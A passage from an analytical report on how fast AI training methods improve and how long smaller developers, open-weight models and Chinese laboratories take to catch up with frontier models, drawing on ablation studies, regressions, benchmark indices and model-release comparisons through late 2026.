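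At 10¹⁶ operations, the reconstruction gives only about a 20-fold gain, while Moore's law would have made computing 32 times cheaper in ten years. Cheaper hardware may therefore have helped very small training runs more than better network designs and training rules did. A 20-fold gain over the period is about 1.3-fold a year, far below the threefold rate assumed earlier in the lag formula. If methods improve 1.3-fold a year and hardware 1.49-fold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait three and a half years to match a result, compared with one and a half years if methods improve threefold.

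The large-scale figures are extrapolations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ operations and that the study extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If they also let the loss at that scale vary, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured progress in each case, so this finding is much more robust than the total. The central estimate is well below the 22,000-fold gain that an earlier statistical study estimated and that these experiments were meant to explain.

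The history is also weak evidence about a follower today, who already uses a transformer and the Chinchilla rule or something better. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The efficiency of ever-larger models of this kind seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but only because the LSTM falls further behind. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. The relevant question for current imitation is whether the gains from newer methods also depend on scale.

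### The nanoGPT experiments

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested five methods on nanoGPT, a small open reproduction of GPT-2. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in large runs. Before running the experiments, they used published results to sort the methods into these two groups.

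The researchers trained every version for 50,000 steps at two model sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps a method needed to match the plain model's final loss. When a method never matched that loss, they instead compared how quickly the plain model reached the method's best loss.

| Method | Category | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
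|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods hurt the smaller model. Both simplify attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares tokens. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, which helps mainly on very long texts. Multi-query attention makes parts of the mechanism share data to save memory. The plain 50-million-parameter model reached the sparse-attention version's best loss in about half as many steps, so a follower who copied sparse attention from a leader's published design would have done worse than one who left it out.

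FlashAttention, a faster way of running the same arithmetic on a GPU, barely changed the number of training steps but cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger. Someone renting GPUs would therefore pay less to train either model.

The evidence for the two categories is weak. The models differ only about twofold in size, and the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by half between them. The results for the larger model also conflict. Sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the plain model (3.418 against 3.542), which by the study's definition should give a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. The results for multi-query attention conflict in the same way, so these figures can't establish whether either method had become neutral or helpful.

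A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the study's first version, raised the more basic objection that multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model faster to run, so testing whether it lowers the loss misses its benefit. The published test of the method supports the objection, as text generation became about twelve times faster with almost no change in quality. Developers who serve many users benefit most from this speedup.

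In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest advances show their value only with a lot of computing. A commenter replies that researchers first found the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in small experiments. The commenter considers it more important whether small experiments can predict large gains.

### Methods that favour small runs

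Some methods help small runs more than large ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compares ten optimisers at four model sizes. The fastest were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for a model with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient for one with 1.2 billion. Developers had often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, partly because they compared their new optimiser with a badly tuned old one.

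Data filtering also helps small training runs. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The raw text gave the worst results when computing was limited, but the best when models had enough computing and at least 330 million parameters. This was because large models could learn something even from poor text, while the filtered sets ran short of text. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, raw text might overtake a standard filter from about 10³⁰ operations. That much computing would cost $2.6 trillion at October 2026 rental prices, so filtering remains worth copying for any follower.

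Better data may be the most valuable thing a small developer can copy. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and relied on a published estimate of about a threefold gain. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han tested it directly by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

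That rate is close to the 1.7- to 1.9-fold yearly saving in the GPT-2 record, which also includes faster software. It suggests that small runs have improved, mainly through data, by more than Gundlach and colleagues' ablations imply. Patel and Han expect data to matter less and model design more at larger scales. The filtering results fit that expectation, but Patel and Han haven't tested it.

### Methods that favour large runs

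The gains from several recent changes do depend on scale, though mostly less than the transformer's did. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports scaling exponents of 0.1168 for a new design called Untied-Grow and 0.1113 for a standard one. By the calculation used for the LSTM, the gain from Untied-Grow increases only 1.12-fold for each tenfold increase in computing, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's computing would still get about 80% of the leader's gain.

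The gain from mixture-of-experts may depend much more on scale. Gundlach and colleagues put it at no more than twofold, based on earlier literature. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, found that the advantage grows as a power of the computing used. It confirmed this prediction with a 17.5-billion-parameter model that was over seven times as efficient as an ordinary equivalent. If that is right, mixture-of-experts helps small followers much less than it helps the leaders and large followers that now use it routinely.

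A method may also help a small run by too little to detect. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs hid any benefit. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, a model with the layers needed about 30% less training text to reach the same MMLU score. The smaller run takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which costs about $2,000 at October 2026 rental prices, while Allen-Zhu puts the larger one at roughly $100,000. A follower who could afford only the smaller run would probably have discarded a useful method.

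Tests that use less computing can sometimes replace larger ones. Allen-Zhu had predicted the benefit by training models with under 100 million parameters on artificial puzzles that isolate particular skills. For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) warns that methods that look better with little computing can do worse with a lot, but shows that fitting a curve to the early part of training can identify which methods will scale.

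### When cheaper computing brings a method into range

Cheaper computing doesn't change the efficiency gain from a scale-independent method. If a dollar buys ten times as much computing and the method doubles efficiency, a follower gets twenty times as much effective computing per dollar. With a scale-dependent method, cheaper computing also increases the gain from the method, because the follower can afford larger training runs.

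If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, computing becomes ten times cheaper in about 5.8 years. A follower spending $26,000 on each run would then go from 10²² operations to 10²³, and the saving from the Chinchilla rule would rise from 3.4-fold to 7.3-fold. Matching one of these runs under the old rule would take 21 times as much computing as before, although the follower's own computing grew only tenfold. A follower spending $2.60 on each run would go from 10¹⁸ operations to 10¹⁹, where the rule still saves almost nothing.

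Falling prices alone do not close the gap, because the leader benefits from them too and may be at a scale where the method helps even more. They help a follower catch up when the method needs a minimum scale to work at all. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that reinforcement learning needs such a minimum, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can be rewarded. A follower whose base model never succeeds gains nothing from copying a leader's reinforcement learning method, but the same method starts to help once the follower can train or download a better base model. Forethought considers this likely, but no experiment has yet measured how the gain changes with scale.

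Scale can also make up for poor execution. Forethought notes that at today's scale even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, because it could lose most of its thousandfold advantage and still have a large one. In a small run, the same mistakes could hide the advantage completely.

DeepSeek's V3 training run was easily large enough to benefit from new methods. According to Sanderson and colleagues, it took 2.8 million GPU-hours and relied partly on mixture-of-experts. Those hours would cost about $7.6 million at October 2026 rental prices for H100s. A university group with a few thousand dollars can copy DeepSeek's published design but should not expect the same saving.

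## Statistical studies of scale, shared methods and company secrets

Most controlled experiments use far less computing than a leading laboratory does, so researchers study larger models by analyzing those that companies have already released. They collect each model's release date, test result and estimated training compute, then work out how much of the improvement over time came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

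### How a regression separates compute from methods

A regression fits one equation to many models at once. In its simplest form,

performance = a + b × ln(compute) + d × year

Comparing models from the same year that used different amounts of compute gives b, and comparing models from different years that used similar amounts gives d. The number of operations needed for a given result then falls by a factor of exp(d ÷ b) each year. Erdil and Besiroglu used the same ratio for image classifiers.

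Because b is in the denominator, underestimating compute's contribution makes methods look better than they are. This mistake is easy to make because newer models have usually had both more compute and better methods. If every developer had raised its compute at exactly the same steady rate, no regression could separate their effects.

### The threefold yearly decline

The estimate that methods become about three times as efficient each year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, and 231 had enough information to use. Their equation is a version of the Chinchilla formula in which model size N and amount of training text D appear separately:

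L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The study used an equation in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year, at a constant rate, and compared about 90 variants by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Across the variants, the required compute halved every 7.5 months at the median, a threefold reduction per year. The 95% range runs from 1.7 months (about 130-fold per year) to 22.5 months (1.4-fold per year).

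Extending the median rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain mentioned in the previous section. Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so they conclude that scale contributed more than methods did.

As a simpler check, Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that matched two older ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, with less compute. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months for ALiBi, which is a 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold saving a year. They do not rely on this check because few models qualified, but its results agree well with the 1.7- to 1.9-fold yearly saving in the GPT-2 retraining record.

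The main equation may also misrepresent the kind of progress that took place. Under it, switching to the transformer gives an 8.4-fold gain for a run of 10²² operations and a 9.6-fold gain for one of 10²⁵, so the advantage hardly grows with scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of several hundredfold at 10²² operations. If they are right, the regression wrongly attributes much of the transformer's growing advantage to a steady stream of new methods. Variants of the equation that allowed exponents to change fitted almost as well, so the data cannot show which explanation is correct.

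### When developers choose their own compute

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the equation gives every developer the same methods at any given date. In reality some are better than others, and a developer decides how much to spend after seeing how well its methods work in small tests. The bias can go either way:

- If developers with better methods also train on more data, the regression credits the data with part of their skill and underestimates progress in methods.
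- If better methods let a developer win with less data, the regression underestimates the value of data and overestimates progress in methods.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression's estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

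The estimate of threefold progress a year may be too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent for data, β, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. If that gap is taken at face value, the estimated rate of progress is nine times too high, and the threefold figure falls to about 1.13-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A rate of 1.13-fold is also hard to reconcile with the retraining experiments, which found faster progress without relying on a regression. The criticism is stronger evidence that the threefold figure is uncertain than that the true rate is close to zero.

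### Newer estimates, from threefold to sixtyfold

Individual tests of AI models soon become too easy, so none provides a long record. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They assume that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

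Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%, and α sets its steepness. Because many models took several tests, the fit can place a model that took only hard tests on the same scale as one that took only easy tests.

To separate the effect of methods from that of compute, the researchers measured how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute), and frontier models gained a further 0.297 a year that compute did not explain. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

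That slope was estimated from twelve models. Using only Llama 2 gives a rate of fourfold a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, a difference the paper could not explain. Estimating the slope from every model with known compute gives 2.7-fold at the frontier, and an ordinary regression on compute and date gives twentyfold. The same scores can therefore support almost any rate in the published range, depending on how the slope is estimated.

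Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates how quickly the least compute used to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it, which is closer to what a follower would want to know. Scher took scores from an index of ten tests and, for each score level, drew a line through the models that successively set a new low for compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines falls 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

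The separate lines range from twofold a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold a year at 45. The steep line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, a gap too large to reflect a week of progress across the field. A commenter objected that the result depends on such wasteful starting points. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another very large model, the average fell to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher's own estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

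The next table applies the lag formula from the section on formal models to these rates, using hardware gains of 49% a year and a follower whose constant budget is a tenth of the leader's.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in operations | Follower's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Training with data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | 2.7 years |
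| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined test scores of frontier models | 6-fold | 1.1 years |
| Scher, median | Least compute for a given test score | 16-fold | 0.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | Least compute for a given test score | 57-fold | 0.5 years |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. The 2024 study covers only how well models predict text, while test scores also reflect gains from post-training, the stages after text prediction. Scher counts only the training of the later model, although its developer may have used outputs from the model that first reached the score. This measure also understates the computing that reasoning models use, because part of it happens after training, when they work through a problem at length before answering.

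Anson Ho, first author of both Ho papers, wrote in a newsletter for Epoch AI that his best guess was that methods improve tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If the high estimates are right, cheaper chips matter little to a follower. When methods improve sixtyfold a year, hardware accounts for only 9% of the follower's catch-up speed, compared with about a quarter at the threefold rate.

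### Shared progress and developers' advantages

All these rates treat progress in methods as something every developer gets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what the whole field gained from what particular companies kept. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, the set of difficult exam questions mentioned earlier. Their equation is

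ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The left side, called the log-odds, keeps rising as a score approaches 100%. The period term captures what all models released around the same time have in common, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage. That advantage can come from private methods, but also from better data, skilled engineers or a larger model used as a teacher.

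Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so any other effect x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x ÷ 0.79). The period effect of 0.69 between early 2023 and late 2024 is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the older threefold estimate, but progress was not steady, since models released between October 2023 and June 2024 already showed the whole gain. Among the ten major developers alone, the same conversion gives a shared gain of only 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from none.

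Developers differ much more in efficiency. In the regression, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, Google about 6 times, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 61 times. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient, but the data include too few of their models to rule out no advantage. The evidence for secret methods is strongest for companies that specialise in small, efficient models and weakest for the laboratories whose secret methods followers most want to copy.

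The public leaderboard that supplied most of the data includes 770 models built on 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues assign each adapted model the compute of its base model. Many small developers in the data probably adapted someone else's model, so an efficiency 61 times theirs is weak evidence of how a small company would fare if it trained its own.

Even within one company and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this gap reflects specialisation and failed experiments, and some must be error in the compute figures, which the equation cannot separate from skill.

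### How much of the frontier compute explains

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, the best of their last, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. They calculate that training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which subtracted 1.3.

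OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, so the study used outside estimates that imply about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A commenter on Scher's post estimates about 2 × 10²⁶, which is consistent with the 2024 OpenAI run described in the first section. If the lower figure is right and the rest of the regression stays the same, compute added 1.9 rather than 2.9, which is about three quarters of the improvement instead of more than all of it.

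Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those outside estimates, which left DeepSeek V3 as the best model, and again found that compute was the largest contributor. But they calculate compute as six times parameters times tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²⁵ operations for DeepSeek V3. The run's 2.8 million GPU-hours would supply about 3 × 10²⁴ at 30% utilisation, and Epoch AI's estimate for a later version of the model is 3.8 × 10²⁴. Mertens and colleagues probably counted all the model's parameters, although it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a small share of them for each token. With the lower figure, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3.

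These corrections are rough because they change single models without changing the regression, but they still matter for a follower. GPT-4.5 probably owed most of its lead to a budget that few could match, whereas DeepSeek came close to the frontier with about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, mostly because of better methods and data.

The results also come mainly from one test. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues find a larger shared gain (11-fold) and a compute share of about 73% at the frontier. They left out ten reasoning models because they lacked data on the computing those models use while answering. With these models included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

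### The falling cost of a fixed score

In the same data, the compute used to reach an older level of performance fell 50-fold. Google's Flan-UL2, trained with about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, was the first model from a major developer to pass a corrected MMLU-Pro score of 15%. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed it with 2.5 × 10²¹. At the October 2026 rental price, that compute would cost about $330,000 for Flan-UL2 and $6,500 for Minitron 4B.

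Shared progress and the companies' own advantages contributed about equally. By the study's conversion, methods available to everyone were equivalent to about a 7.5-fold saving in compute, and Nvidia's advantage over Google was equivalent to another tenfold. A follower who learned only the shared methods would have got only the 7.5-fold saving.

Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the larger model's outputs. The 2.5 × 10²¹ operations cover only the retraining. A follower with no larger model to start from could not have reached the score for $6,500 this way.

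When Mertens and colleagues include small developers, the reduction grows to nearly 8,000-fold, but they don't break this figure down. Relative to Flan-UL2, it would imply a model trained with about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, fewer than Karpathy used in his January reproduction of GPT-2. Such a model would be unlikely to answer difficult exam questions better than chance. A wrong compute figure or a model tuned to the test is a more likely explanation than an 8,000-fold advance. Studies that look for the model trained with the least compute at each performance level are especially prone to such errors. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year until Scher corrected the compute figures for a few models.

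### Why small released models improved faster than small experiments

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found slow progress in small models, yet small released models seem to have improved very fast. "Small" means different things in the two cases. Minitron 4B used about 25,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM runs in those experiments, enough for some scale-dependent methods to help. The experiments also held the training data fixed and measured loss, while a company selling a small model can use any data and wants high test scores.

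Better data is the explanation with the most direct support, because researchers have varied data separately from other factors. Patel and Han, for example, found a much larger gain from newer data than from newer training recipes. But good data is no longer cheap. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data and related costs, including the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. Followers can benefit from this progress only where someone publishes the data.

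Post-training adds a further gain, which a comparison of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba helps to isolate. Scher found that the newer model, released seven and a half months after the other, used about a tenth of the compute. The base versions performed about equally well, so the tenfold reduction preceded post-training, but after post-training the newer model was clearly better. One pair of models from one company cannot establish a general rate, but it does show that post-training does not account for all of the improvement in efficiency.

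It is harder to say exactly what made post-training more effective. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that companies began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing per answer within the same few months. Progress sped up on other measures around then, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Some of the gain may therefore be limited to the kinds of tasks companies trained for.

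Distillation can appear to save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, counting only the student's training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, excluding or including distilled models hardly changed the result (sixfold versus fivefold a year). This test is weak because companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation. The study by Mertens and colleagues counts distillation as part of the developer's advantage, so it cannot separate a company's own ideas from its access to a bigger model.

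Tuning to the tests appears to explain little. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated models' capability twice, once from tests whose results leading companies had published and once from tests that no leading company had reported. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units, or less than three months of frontier progress, and random divisions of the tests often produced a gap that large. But the comparison used only 19 tests and averaged over many models, so it could easily miss a small model that its developer had tuned to one test.

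### Faster progress that leaders do not publish

The loss of a base model avoids some of these problems, because post-training does not affect it. In figures OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's. Another improvement of that size would take more than three and a half years at the rate METR's researchers fitted to the years before 2026, but about six months at the rate since early 2026. A follower that kept improving at the old rate would need seven years to match one year of OpenAI's recent progress.

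Much of that acceleration may come from better methods, as the METR researcher quoted earlier believes. For a follower, a private gain in efficiency works exactly like a bigger budget for the leader. If the leader's secret methods multiply the value of its compute by P, the lag formula becomes

lag = (ln R + ln P) ÷ (ln g + ln s)

Suppose the leader spends ten times as much as the follower and its secret methods give it another tenfold advantage. With the threefold yearly gain in shared methods assumed earlier, the secret methods lengthen the follower's wait from 1.5 years to 3.1. If the value of the secret methods also doubles every year, the lag grows by five and a half months each year, even though chips keep getting cheaper for both.

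Followers wait longer only for results that depend on the secret methods. A follower trying to match an older model is no worse off, and once the methods leak, every result costs the follower a tenth as much. Faster research at a leading laboratory can therefore delay followers at first and then help them catch up quickly. Which effect is larger depends on how long the methods stay secret.

The regressions cannot measure this well. Mertens and colleagues use data that end in March 2025, before the acceleration, and model each company's advantage as constant. If a laboratory's private methods improve while its training runs grow, the estimated effect of compute can include part of the improvement from those methods, which is the bias Whitfill described. Correcting it would require reliable compute figures for the newest closed models, which leading companies have largely stopped publishing.

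## How far open and Chinese models trail the frontier

Release dates and test scores are still public, unlike compute figures, so researchers can measure the lag directly by checking when a leader first reached the current score of a follower's model. Most of these researchers track open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese companies with far smaller budgets than their American rivals.

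### Lags on general tests

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many tests on one scale, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did in the study described earlier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. Epoch AI's previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average gap of three months.

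The estimated average lag of four months depends on what "significantly better" means. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

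Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, so K2.5 was 173 days behind if any higher score counts as better. If a difference of 1.8 points counts as a tie, the first clearly better model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November, and the lag was 70 days.

The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate. Open models were on average 8 points below closed ones, about the same gap as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

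Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and American companies developed every model that led the index in that time. The average lag is probably longer for Chinese models than for open models because American companies such as Meta released some of the best open models early in the period.

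A US government test found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models, trailed the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, ran the test in April 2026. That was in the middle of the period for which Epoch AI found a shorter average lag of four months.

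The newest estimates of the lag are shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted back from the day a model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a follower's lag increases every day until its next release. An autumn report from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covered in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), puts leading open models two to five months behind.

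Raschka's figures for earlier models show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December 2026. That is almost three times the lag of Moonshot's model at release, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of computing power. A company's lag therefore also depends on its skill, its priorities and which models it chooses to publish.

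### Lags on particular skills

Open models are further behind in some skills than on general indices. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. On long simulated attacks, it performed more like Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

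According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity in October 2026, and open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the rise was steady, a seven-month lag left open models about 36 percentage points behind.

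In 2025, the same organisation found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. This is the most visible form of the access effect, but it concerns the cost of running a model, not training it. The developer may have spent heavily on training the small model, or trained it on the outputs of a large one.

### Why the true lag may be longer

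Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. If so, an index built mostly from public tests would make followers look closer to the frontier than they are in ordinary use. The pattern has exceptions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a fully private set of office tasks, with a rating of 1543 against 1574.

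Leaders also use their strongest models internally before they release them, and keep some from the public altogether. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. The public could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out in June. A follower that matched Fable 5 would therefore have been up to three and a half months further behind Anthropic's researchers than the release dates suggest. The figure is uncertain because the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic announced.

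The lag can also be shorter when measured backward than when measured forward. The usual measure is backward-looking: how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Someone deciding how long a new capability will stay rare needs to know when followers will reach the leader's current level. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the backward-looking measure, but that Moonshot would need until late December to match Mythos Preview, more than eight months after that model was announced.

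That forecast may have been too pessimistic. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index in early November. Fable 5.1 scored higher on that index than Fable 5, which scaling01 estimated to be about as capable as Mythos Preview. The comparison mixes two indices, so it is weak evidence.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, which had about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

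Outside tests gave very different pictures of how close it was:

- Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a 13-point gain over Moonshot's previous model, which put K3 third on its main index, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.
- K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding by the evaluation platform Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).
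- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scaling01 reports that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.
- In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models completed 28.5.

The estimated lag varies several-fold depending on the test. scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' main index. Raschka's 95 days comes from another index by the same company, and the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months comes from a preliminary score on Epoch AI's scale. More than half of the main index's weight comes from coding and agent tasks, which K3 did well on. Epoch AI's scale also covers mathematics and adjusts for how hard each test is, so it is a better guide to general capability.

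K3's launch revived an argument about whether Chinese laboratories have enough computing power to compete. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that they were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind disagreed. She argued that K3 undermined the assumption that computing power determines capability, and that a small laboratory with good judgement can train a frontier model even if it cannot afford to serve one to many users. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had similarly said earlier in the year that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so concentrated on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

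Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis agreed that a talented team had made up for much of the deficit, but added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 in coding, which would put it several months behind. He also noticed that it used a lot of tokens to answer.

Moonshot's announcement doesn't state how many operations it used to train Kimi K3 or how much text it trained on, but the model's design allows a rough estimate. Genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that K3 uses 104.2 billion of its parameters for each token, more than twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. At six operations per active parameter for each token, training on a trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. Assuming Moonshot used 20 to 50 trillion tokens, the main stage of training took between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and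 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That would cost $32 million to $80 million at the October 2026 rental price, not counting any reinforcement learning.

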